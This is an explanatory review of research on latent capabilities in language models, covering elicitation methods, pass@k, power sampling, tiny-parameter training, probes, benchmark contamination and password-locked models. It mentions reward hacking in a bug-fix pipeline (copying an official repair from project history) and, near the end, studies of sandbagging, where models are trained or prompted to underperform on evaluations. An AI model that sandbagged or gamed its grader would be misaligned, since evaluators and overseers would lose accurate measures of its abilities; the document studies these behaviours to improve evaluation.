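# Latent Capabilities of Language Models and the Limits of Training Data Generation

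## What does it mean for a model to have an ability it does not show?

A latent capability is an ability that a language model does not show by default but that developers can bring out with little added information. For example, a model may fail at a task when simply asked to do it, but succeed when the prompt includes a worked example or after brief training on similar tasks. This suggests that the ability was in some sense already there. A model that lacks the ability would need longer training or new information to gain it. The difference matters to developers deciding which training data to pay for and to evaluators testing models for dangerous abilities.

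### Pretraining and post-training

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues text whether or not the continuation is what a user wants. Given an exam question, a base model may answer it or write more exam questions, since many web pages contain lists of them.

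Post-training is all training after pretraining that shapes how the model behaves. An early commercial example was InstructGPT, which OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced as a version of the base model GPT-3 that was better at following instructions. Hired workers wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's outputs, and OpenAI trained the model on both. The workers preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. OpenAI suggested that the procedure "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to elicit through prompts alone. It reasoned that post-training could teach the model little because it used less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining.

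OpenAI still described AI development in these terms in its November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence*: first train a predictor on a large dataset, then use prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to elicit its latent capabilities. The 2% argument is weaker now. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, report that the leading labs have kept increasing the computation they use for reinforcement learning, so a small amount of computation can no longer serve as proof that post-training adds little.

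Supervised fine-tuning, one of the two main ways post-training uses data, trains a model on example answers called demonstrations, raising the probability it assigns to each one, token by token. A person can write the demonstrations, a search program can find them, or another model can produce them, which is called distillation. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that the training objective is the same in all these cases. How much a model can gain from imitation therefore depends on the demonstrations.

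Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example answers. The model makes complete attempts at a task, called rollouts. A grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be an answer key, a set of software tests or another model with a scoring guide. RL suits work that is easier to check than to demonstrate, including much of mathematics and programming. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees considered supervised fine-tuning more practical when good answers are easy to produce but hard to score reliably.

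### One bug fix, from the task to the weights

*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete recipe for training a model to repair software, and the recipe shows what a data pipeline has to supply.

A bug-fix task consists of a written report of the problem, a copy of the code from before the repair, and two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail until the bug is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests already pass and must keep passing, so a repair that breaks something else does not count. An attempt solves the task only if every test in both groups passes.

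The task also needs an RL environment, the setting in which the model works. Here it is a container, a small isolated computer system with the code and test software installed. The model can run commands, view and edit files, and submit its work. On each turn, it writes some reasoning and an action, then receives the computer's output, for up to 150 turns. Song and colleagues blocked two commands that display a project's history, because that history may contain the official repair. A model that copied the repair would earn full marks without having found the bug. This would be reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require.

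The team had two teacher models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, try to solve each bug between 3 and 12 times. It discarded the failed attempts, along with any bugs that the teachers solved every time or never. It then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an openly available coding model, on the remaining recordings. The training objective excluded the computer's replies, so the model learned to act rather than to predict what the terminal would print.

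In the RL stage, Qwen made its own attempts, four at each of 32 bugs per batch. In the basic scheme, an attempt scores 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then subtracts from each score the average score of the other three attempts at that bug. If one attempt in four succeeds, it gets 1 − 0 = 1, and each failure gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. The weight update makes the tokens of the successful attempt more likely and those of the failures less likely. If all four succeed or all four fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that bug, which is why, as Barber and Denain explain, a task with a pass rate of 0% or 100% is useless for such training.

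The original Qwen model solved 6.2% of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 57.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 61.4% after RL. The 6.2% figure comes from somewhat different surrounding software, so the size of the gain from supervised fine-tuning is approximate.

Early in RL, about a fifth of the rollouts scored zero because they ran out of turns or text before the model submitted anything. When Song and colleagues tested the unsubmitted code, they found that 24.3% of these rollouts had fixed the bug. The model had kept writing and rerunning tests instead of submitting its work. The team then made the system submit automatically at the limit and gave these submissions half credit if the repair worked. The model could already repair those bugs, but the original scoring had discouraged it from attempts that worked.

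It is much harder to say whether the rise from 6.2% to 57.8% also brought out an ability Qwen already had. Qwen was not a base model at the start, since its developers had already trained it to follow instructions. The demonstrations came from other models and may have contained know-how that Qwen lacked, so the higher score could reflect a new ability or an existing one.

### Bringing an ability out and putting one in

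Elicitation means making a model reliably show an ability it already has, by prompting, sampling or training. Capability creation means training a model to do something it could not practically do before. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance under a given method and the best performance anyone could elicit from it.

All three definitions depend on what a model "already has", which researchers define differently. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when average performance is clearly above a baseline and remains so after small changes of wording. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) can elicit it, and absent if the model needs explicit training.

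That rule is easy to apply, but it treats all training alike, even training that changes very little of the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports experiments that trained only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters and left the rest of the model alone. This recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. So few parameters are unlikely to hold a new skill, so the training probably directed the model to one it already had.

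A better dividing line is how much information someone has to add. *Bits That Count* finds that a single training example can sometimes unlock a large part of a model's maximum performance, while teaching a new ability to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains how one example can do this. The question "What is 2 + 2?" has several defensible answers, including "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". One example shows the model which kind of answer to give without teaching it any arithmetic. If a learner must choose among 1,024 equally likely rules and an example is compatible with only one of them, that example removes ten bits of uncertainty about the rule, even if its answer is a single word.

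Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn the idea into a measure, the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. Prompts, training examples and weight changes can all be parts of such a program, so their sizes can be compared. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit. "Latent" is a matter of degree, because the measure sets no length below which an ability counts as latent. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose one cut-off and prefer to report the whole trade-off between length and score.

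*Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) criticizes evaluators for treating scores as measurements of capability without defining capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities is really a claim about a test configuration if it omits the elicitation method. It cites work by the evaluation group METR in which results on certain tasks for AI agents depended much more on the elicitation method than on the model version. A low score may therefore reflect the tester's method as much as the model.

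### Why "the model could produce it" is too weak a test

Having an ability must require more than some chance of producing the right output, because every model has that chance. The softmax, the function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities, gives each token a probability above zero, so in principle every text has some probability. Even a program that picks tokens at random, which has no mathematical ability, could write a correct proof. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would write a particular 100-token proof about once in 10^470 tries.

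Li and Liu's practical repair is accessible support, the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. Elicitation makes behaviours inside this set more frequent, and creation changes the set itself. Neither belongs to one training method. Demonstrations from a stronger model may bring in behaviour that was out of reach, and rewards may only make a rare behaviour common. (Li and Liu go on to divide post-training into four regimes, from behaviour the base model produces readily to behaviour it cannot reach.)

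They offer accessible support as a diagnostic concept with no single correct way to estimate it. What falls inside it depends on the model, the sampling method, the evaluation signal and the computing budget. A laboratory that samples a million answers may find an ability that a user who samples ten would miss. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) handles the same problem by setting two thresholds on the model's chance of success. It counts tasks below the lower threshold, which is very small, as impossible for the model, tasks above the higher one as reliably solvable, and tasks in between as uncertain.

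An ability can be outside a model's accessible support and still count as latent when judged by added information. Suppose a model solves a kind of puzzle only when the prompt contains one worked example. Ten thousand attempts without the example may all fail, which puts the ability outside accessible support if the budget covers only repeated sampling. The ability is still latent, because one example is enough to elicit it. A claim that a model lacks an ability is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both what help the model had and how many attempts it made.

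The usual way to count attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Hence

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, its pass@1 is 1%, and most users would conclude that it cannot solve the problem. Its pass@10 is about 10%, and its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. For a problem that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts, pass@256 is only about 2.5%, and reaching 92% takes about 25,700 attempts.

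These figures treat 1% as the true rate, but a single success in 100 attempts is weak evidence for that. A model with a true rate of 0.3% would succeed at least once in 100 attempts about a quarter of the time, and its pass@256 is 54%. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) warn in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that putting a measured success rate directly into the formula gives values that are too low on average. They instead draw n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c successes, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The attempts must be independent draws from the model for the same prompt, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses.

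The formula also applies to one problem at a time. Song and colleagues' final model solved 61.4% of the benchmark in one attempt and 76.2% in at least one of eight attempts. If every bug had had a 61.4% chance of repair, eight attempts would have solved practically all of them. The 61.4% is an average over many bugs that the model nearly always repairs and others that it almost never repairs. A high pass@k means little where guessing is easy. Blind guessing on a question with four options gives a pass@16 of 99%.

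When a model fails at a task, it may lack the ability, or it may have a latent ability that nobody has made the data to bring out. Default behaviour cannot distinguish the two cases because, as Donoway and colleagues note, both can produce the same score before training. For a developer, the distinction determines whether a handful of good examples will be enough or the model needs far more data or a stronger base. For a safety evaluator, it determines how much protection a model's failure on a test offers, since someone with few resources may be able to bring out a dangerous latent ability.

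## What is the evidence that models hold abilities they do not show?

Researchers mainly look for unshown abilities by changing how they sample a model's answers without changing its weights, training only a handful of parameters, measuring how short a program can be and still get a high score from the model, or reading the model's internal activity directly. If a method adds very little information and performance rises sharply, the model probably had the ability already. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, and some of it may reflect memorized test problems rather than problem-solving skill.

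### Better answers from unchanged weights

Ordinary sampling builds an answer one random token at a time, so a model can assign a high probability to a correct solution and still write something else. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested how well models perform when their more likely answers are sampled more often. Their method, power sampling, uses no training, example problems or grader.

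It replaces p(x), the model's probability for a complete answer x, with a sharpened probability proportional to p(x)^α, where α is greater than 1. With α = 4, the value that worked best, an answer twice as likely as another becomes 2^4 = 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature, a standard setting, looks similar but sharpens the choice of each token separately, without regard to where that token leads. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with an imaginary model that must answer 2 + 2. The model starts by planning in 40% of attempts and gets 95% of those right. It guesses in the other 60% and gets 55% of those right, so ordinary sampling gives the right answer 71% of the time. A low temperature (α = 4 for each token) favors the likelier first step, which is guessing, so the model guesses 84% of the time and accuracy rises only to 74%.

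Sharpening complete answers works better here. The planned, correct answer is the most likely, with probability 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, because the guesses are split between a right answer (0.33) and a wrong one (0.27). After sharpening, the model gives the planned, correct answer 55% of the time, and total accuracy is 86%.

Computing the sharpened distribution exactly would require a sum over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from 1953 that needs only the ratio of two texts' probabilities:

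1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The program replaces the old text x with the new text x′ with probability min(1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)]). Here q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current text is x. The q terms correct for the fact that rewriting produces some texts more readily than others.
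4. After ten such rewrites, the model writes the next block. Later rewrites can still reach back into earlier text.

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling and 74.8% with power sampling. It scored 78.5% after training on similar problems with GRPO, a common RL algorithm. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the base model scored 57.3% with power sampling, while the RL model, trained only on mathematics, scored 53.7%.

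Sampling at a low temperature alone raised the MATH500 score to 69.0%, which is much of the gain from the elaborate sampler. Ji and colleagues also tried majority voting, which takes the most common final answer from 16 attempts. This scored 78.9%, slightly above the RL model, again without a grader.

Power sampling was slow at first. Karan and Du report that it generates 8.84 times the usual number of tokens on MATH500, and three faster versions followed in 2026. Ji and colleagues proved that the sharpened distribution is the low-temperature distribution with each token's probability multiplied by a factor, which is larger when the token leads to likelier continuations. They estimate this factor by having the model generate several continuations from each of eight candidate tokens. In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) generate 64 answers in parallel, regularly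 dropping the unlikely ones and copying the likely ones. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewrite answers only where the model is unsure of the next token, which makes their sampler up to 12.6 times faster than the original.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. The teams measured cost in different ways.

| Method | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | One answer |
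| Low temperature | 69.0% | About the same |
| Power sampling (October 2025) | 74.8% | About 9 times the tokens |
| Version with trial continuations (January 2026) | 75.8% | 0.22 minutes per problem, against 2.5 for the original |
| Version with parallel answers (February 2026) | 76.1% | 1.46 times the usual waiting time |
| Version guided by uncertainty (June 2026) | 75.8% | 1.1 to 4.5 times faster than the original |
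| Majority vote | 78.9% | 16 answers |
| RL with GRPO | 78.5% | Training, then one answer |

The size of these gains depends on the test set-up. Karan and Du measured 32.9% on HumanEval for the general model Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary sampling, and 62.2% with power sampling. Azizi and colleagues measured 64.0% for the same model with ordinary sampling, which is higher than Karan and Du's score with power sampling. In Azizi and colleagues' set-up, the original power sampler added 12 points instead of 29. For a smaller model, Phi-3.5-mini, the power sampler scored 62.8% on HumanEval, below the 65.9% from a low temperature alone. Some of the "hidden ability" in the first results probably came from how the testers prompted the model or read its answers.

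Another result supports the idea that RL had much the same effect as the sampler. Ji and colleagues applied their version of the sampler to DeepSeek-Math-7B before and after RL. It raised the MATH500 score from 36.2% to 46.4% before RL, but only from 49.2% to 50.2% afterward, as one would expect if training had already made the likely answers more frequent.

Power sampling can reveal an ability only where the model's likely answers are also its good ones. Suppose a model gives one of two answers to a problem, a wrong one with probability 0.6 and a right one with probability 0.4. Sharpening with α = 4 cuts the chance of the right answer from 40% to 16%. A poor score under power sampling therefore does not show that an ability is missing. A large gain is better evidence that the model already had the ability, because the method adds no information about the problems.

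### Training thirteen numbers

Training can also add very little information if it changes very little of the model. LoRA, a common method for efficient fine-tuning, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, even the smallest LoRA addition has about 3 million parameters. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduced TinyLoRA, which can shrink the addition to a single parameter.

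TinyLoRA takes the strongest directions of each weight matrix W from a standard decomposition, UΣVᵀ, and changes the matrix to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

The matrices P₁ to Pᵤ are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which all layers of the model can share. Changing one of these numbers shifts many weights at once in a direction fixed before training.

Reinforcement learning (RL) on just 13 parameters, 26 bytes in total, brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, compared with a baseline of 76% reported by Morris and colleagues. Supervised fine-tuning of the same parameters reached 83%. With 120 parameters, RL reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning 84%. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million trained parameters.

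However, the baseline is doubtful. A results table in the same paper lists the untrained 7B model at 88.2%, a figure from earlier work, and the 3B model at 76.0%. If 88.2% is right, RL on 13 numbers added only three or four points on GSM8K, and supervised fine-tuning of the same size made the model worse.

The harder tests leave more room for improvement. The untrained 7B model averaged 40.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K. It averaged 50.1% with 13 trained numbers, 53.2% with 196, and 55.2% when RL changed all 7.6 billion parameters. Training 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the full gain, and training 196 gave 87%. The figures for the untrained and fully trained models again come from the earlier work, so small differences in set-up may affect these shares.

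Morris and colleagues attribute the advantage of RL to what the model has to learn in each kind of training. A demonstration includes the steps that make the answer correct, but also one writer's wording, layout and choice of method. The demonstration doesn't mark which of these features matter, so supervised fine-tuning makes the model fit them all, and 13 numbers cannot hold that much detail.

In RL, the model generates its own attempts, so the only new information is the grader's verdict, which is at most one bit per attempt if the grader only marks attempts right or wrong. Features that help solve the problem correlate with high scores, while the effects of irrelevant wording tend to cancel out over many attempts. A small update can therefore be enough if the model already produces the useful behaviour some of the time.

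Morris and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, but their comparison does not isolate it because the demonstrations did not come from the model being trained. They note that supervised fine-tuning might behave differently on the model's own outputs. Finding a small update can also take many attempts. The GSM8K run used about 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts each time, for a total of roughly 90,000 graded attempts. The 26 bytes measure how much the model had to change and do not include the data needed to find that change.

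Tiny updates can also draw out abilities when the parameters are chosen at random. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Even tens of thousands is a minute share of a model with billions of parameters.

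Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and training only had to change its style, for example towards longer answers with more steps. In their experiments, larger models came within 5% of their best score with fewer trained parameters, which fits this explanation.

However, the effect varied by model family. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters and needed about 500 to reach 85% on GSM8K. Qwen's pretraining may therefore have included something that Llama's lacked.

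### How short can the program be?

The idea that post-training mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining is older than these experiments. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (*LIMA*, 2023) fine-tuned a base model on only 1,000 selected examples and got a capable assistant. They proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", while later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. This became known as the superficial alignment hypothesis ("alignment" here means adapting a model to users).

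The claim was hard to test because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) took the claim to imply that performance should level off after training on a few examples, but found that it kept rising on many tasks. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) counted knowledge as superficial only if retraining the model's last layer could bring it out, and found that reasoning tasks needed more than this superficial knowledge.

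Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace these rival readings with their measure of program length, which they call task complexity. They write it as C(T_δ | θ) and measure it in bits. Here θ is the model's weights, δ is the target score, and T is the task, which consists of a range of inputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring outputs.

Without θ, the program must contain everything needed to solve the task, and its shortest length is C(T_δ). The difference between the two lengths,

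I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ),

is the information that the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis says that for many useful tasks the program would be long without the model and is short with it.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs that store prompts and training examples in compressed form. The model itself does the compression, so text that it predicts well adds few bits to the program. The bit count does not include standard software libraries or the work of finding the program.

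Some of the programs are very short. The base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, but a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Programs this short can hold a prompt or a few examples but are too small to hold a French dictionary.

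Higher scores required much larger programs. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 150 kilobytes, and far larger programs improved the score little. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, performance levelled off only at about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. Either the last part of SmolLM3's performance was not latent in any useful sense, or a shorter program exists that nobody found. The method cannot distinguish these possibilities because it gives only an upper limit on the size of the shortest program.

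By the same measure, pretraining made good performance possible, and post-training let much shorter programs reach it. With random weights, the best score any program got from Olmo3-7B on GSM8K was 1.1%. After pretraining, the best score was 67.6%, but reaching it took a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made almost no difference to the score.

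Post-training also raised the best score, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3 on mathematics. Some of that gain may be new ability. The post-training data for both models included the benchmarks' training sets, and this direct practice could also have shortened the programs. To separate the effect of practice, Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested translation and a language-inference task.

These results help to explain the 13-parameter experiment. It began with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already gone through post-training, so most of the work of making its mathematical ability accessible may already have been done. The 26 bytes show how little work remained, but they do not measure how much the earlier post-training had contributed.

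The restated hypothesis addresses the critics' objection by including a target score, since a short program can be enough to do a task fairly well even when doing it very well takes a long one. It is also easier to satisfy than the 2023 claim, because it covers many tasks rather than nearly all knowledge. No one can yet calculate I(T_δ; θ), since that would require finding the shortest program that solves mathematics problems without any model. The strong evidence is the contrast between random and pretrained weights, since the same kinds of program achieve almost nothing with random weights.

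### Information that the model does not state

A model's internal activity may contain information that does not appear in its answers. Researchers look for this information by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers one layer of the model produces for a text. If the probe can predict some property of the text, the layer contains information about that property.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, studied what a model registers about a user's request before it writes anything. They labelled each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether fulfilling it would change something in the world, as making a booking does. These three yes-or-no labels give eight classes. They trained probes on 1,600 labelled requests and tested them on 920 others. They also explained the classes to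 each model, showed it four examples and asked it to classify the same 920 requests.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got all three labels right for 94.0% of requests, compared with 68.0% for the model's written answers. Only the probes were right on 29.6% of requests, and only the written answers were right on 3.6%. The gap was 25 to 38 points for three other models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families.

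Much of this gap may come from the test itself. The probes learned from 1,600 examples, while the model saw only four. The labels also follow conventions that are hard to guess. For example, "find a hotel" counts as a request that changes nothing, even if the user plainly means to book one. Classifiers trained on the same 1,600 examples, using only the text of the requests, reached 83% to 86%. They also beat the model's written answers by a wide margin, although they had no access to the models' internal activity and so could not have read any hidden knowledge from it.

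The probes' lead over these text classifiers, 8 to 11 points for Llama, is better evidence that the model's internal activity added something. The lead grew when Choo and colleagues used misleading wording, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already states the number asked for. On such questions, the probes for Llama scored 60.5% and the text classifiers 36% to 39%. The probes therefore detect more than obvious keywords, but they are far less reliable than the 94% suggests.

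Even a reliable signal would not by itself establish a usable ability, because a probe can pick up information that has no effect on what the model does next. Choo and colleagues did not test whether their models used the signal when choosing tools. To find out, researchers would have to alter the signal inside the model and see whether its choices change.

Grammar tests can compare the ability a model holds with the ability it shows, without a trained probe. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) used 121,305 sentence pairs in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ in one word form, as when "remains" replaces "remain" in "Many details remain to be worked out". The implicit test checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence. The explicit test asks the model which sentence is correct.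 Random guessing would score 50% on both tests.

The implicit score averaged 78.3% and the explicit score 69.6% across the largest post-trained model in each of six families. For Llama 3 8B, the scores were 79.2% and 57.3%, a gap of 22 points. The model often assigned a higher probability to the correct sentence, but its answers did not reliably identify that sentence as correct. This is cleaner evidence than the probe result because the implicit score comes directly from the model's probabilities, not from a classifier trained on labelled data.

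The pattern was far from universal. Gemma 4 scored higher on the explicit test (82.3%) than on the implicit one (76.1%). In the Gemma 3 family, the gap for the languages with the most online text shrank from 23 points in the smallest model to 4 in the largest. For the languages with the least text, implicit scores were often so close to chance that they showed little hidden knowledge. But Chen and Jumelet raised scores in many of these languages by first adding a short statement, in the language itself, that a sentence in that language follows, so the implicit test can miss knowledge too.

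It is also debatable whether the models had a hidden ability. Preferring a correct sentence is part of writing well, while judging two sentences on request is a separate task that requires following instructions and comparing options. Many fluent native speakers would struggle to explain why a sentence is wrong. The results show that one ability does not guarantee the other, and that testing a model only by asking it questions can underestimate its abilities.

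### Memory of the test problems

The mathematical results depend heavily on Qwen models, which respond unusually well to almost any training. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using RL with correct rewards and with deliberately faulty ones. Correct rewards raised its MATH500 score by 29.1 points, random rewards by 21.4, and rewards for wrong answers by 24.1. The same faulty rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

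Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something the model already did. Shao and colleagues traced it to GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. With random rewards, this limit favours behaviour that is already common. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, often worked through problems by writing code without running it, and the share of its answers that did this rose from 65% to more than 90% during training.

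In one respect this is the strongest evidence for latent ability in this section, because the rewards could not have taught the model any mathematics. It also means that a rise in Qwen's scores is weak evidence of what good rewards contribute, or of what would happen with another model.

Another explanation is that the model remembered the problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's rate fell to zero. The older problems, or close copies of them, were very probably in its pretraining data.

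Contamination of this kind directly affects power sampling, because memorised solutions have a high probability under the model and the sampler favours high-probability text. A tiny update could likewise make the model recall known problems. In either case, the model would have a latent ability to remember answers, which would be of little value on new problems.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the pretraining data. Accurate rewards consistently improved Qwen's performance on these problems, while random and wrong rewards did not. Contamination may therefore explain much of the surprising success of such rewards on older benchmarks, but it does not explain all of RL's effect on Qwen.

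Results from other models also limit how much of the improvement memorized test problems can explain. Power sampling improved DeepSeek-Math and Phi-3.5-mini on MATH500, and small updates improved Llama, though less easily than Qwen. The short programs worked with Olmo3 and SmolLM3, whose developers have published the training data, so other researchers can search it for test problems. None of this rules out contamination, because MATH and GSM8K have been public since 2021 and copies are widespread online.

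The evidence also covers a narrow range of models and subjects. Guo and colleagues tested their sampler on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and Choo and colleagues used models of 7 to 9 billion. Ji and colleagues found a similar effect in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose MATH500 score rose from 57.7% to 74.8%. Morris and colleagues warn that their result may not carry over from mathematics to science or creative writing. All these methods need a model's weights or detailed probabilities, which the developers of the strongest closed models do not publish.

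On a cautious reading, the experiments show that small open models can do substantially better at mathematics than their default answers suggest, and that very little added information can be enough to bring out the better performance. They don't show how much of the improvement is reasoning and how much is recall, because nobody knew beforehand exactly what the models could do. Researchers can avoid that problem by measuring an ability first and then training the model to hide it.

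## When an ability is known to be there, how much data brings it out?

A password-locked model performs well on a task only when the prompt contains a password. Researchers train models this way to hide an ability they can fully measure, then try to recover it without the password. For tasks with long answers, a single demonstration is often enough. Multiple-choice questions have required a few hundred, and fine-tuning has failed to remove some locks. Hidden abilities that arise naturally may need more data, because the training that locks a model also trains it to use the hidden skill.

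### Hiding an ability of known size

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design because researchers knew of only a few natural cases to study. Under the paper's definition, a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. For translating French words, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but it could not include a French–English dictionary, because the dictionary would supply the ability itself.

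For programming, they built the locked model in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a coding model, Deepseek-7B-Coder, on solutions written by GPT-4. This gave a strong model.
2. They fine-tuned a much smaller model, Pythia-1B, to imitate the strong one. This gave a weak model that attempts the problems but solves far fewer.
3. They trained another copy of the Deepseek model on answers from both. It learned to answer like the strong model when the password was present and like the weak model otherwise.

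The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. Most of the training prompts without the password contained another phrase instead, so the model learned to respond to the password in particular.

The locked model's score without the password is the starting point, and its score with the password is the ceiling. A method's success is the share of the gap between them that it closes. If a model solves 10% of problems without the password and 50% with it, and training raises the first score to 46%, the training has closed 36 of the 40 percentage points, or 90% of the gap.

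### One demonstration or several hundred

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on four tasks. Three need long answers: writing programs, solving mathematics problems and explaining what is wrong with a piece of code. On these, fine-tuning on one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than 4. The fourth task, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects called MMLU, took a few hundred demonstrations.

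The likely reason is that a long answer gives the model more information. A full program shows in hundreds of places what a competent answer looks like. With four options, the letter of the right one carries at most two bits, and a model can easily memorise it.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, became better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their full ability, however many demonstrations they saw. Even correct demonstrations were sometimes not enough. Training on the strong model's explanations of code faults brought the locked model up to its score with the password, but training on reference explanations never did, probably because the locked model could not imitate their style well.

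This is a problem for evaluators who have no expert answers to train on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If Claude 3 was much better than the earlier model, this method could have understated its abilities.

Extra demonstrations can still make the outcome more reliable. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied models prompted to answer wrongly. Training on four demonstrations raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU accuracy from 27% to an average of 64% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points. With 16 demonstrations, the average was 74% and the standard deviation was 2 points. Four demonstrations raised accuracy much more here than in the 2024 MMLU experiment,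 probably because an instruction in the prompt is easier to override than behavior trained into the weights.

Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned password-locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single domain, such as one branch of mathematics. This usually recovered as much ability in the other domains as training on demonstrations from all of them. When a model was locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of either one unlocked the other. This worked even when each domain had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with.

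This method did not unlock a model that was locked on a narrower range of tasks. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested two locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and two partner organisations. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Future models might attempt it, and locked models serve as stand-ins for models that do. One locked model underperformed on many tasks, and the other only on a set of hacking puzzles.

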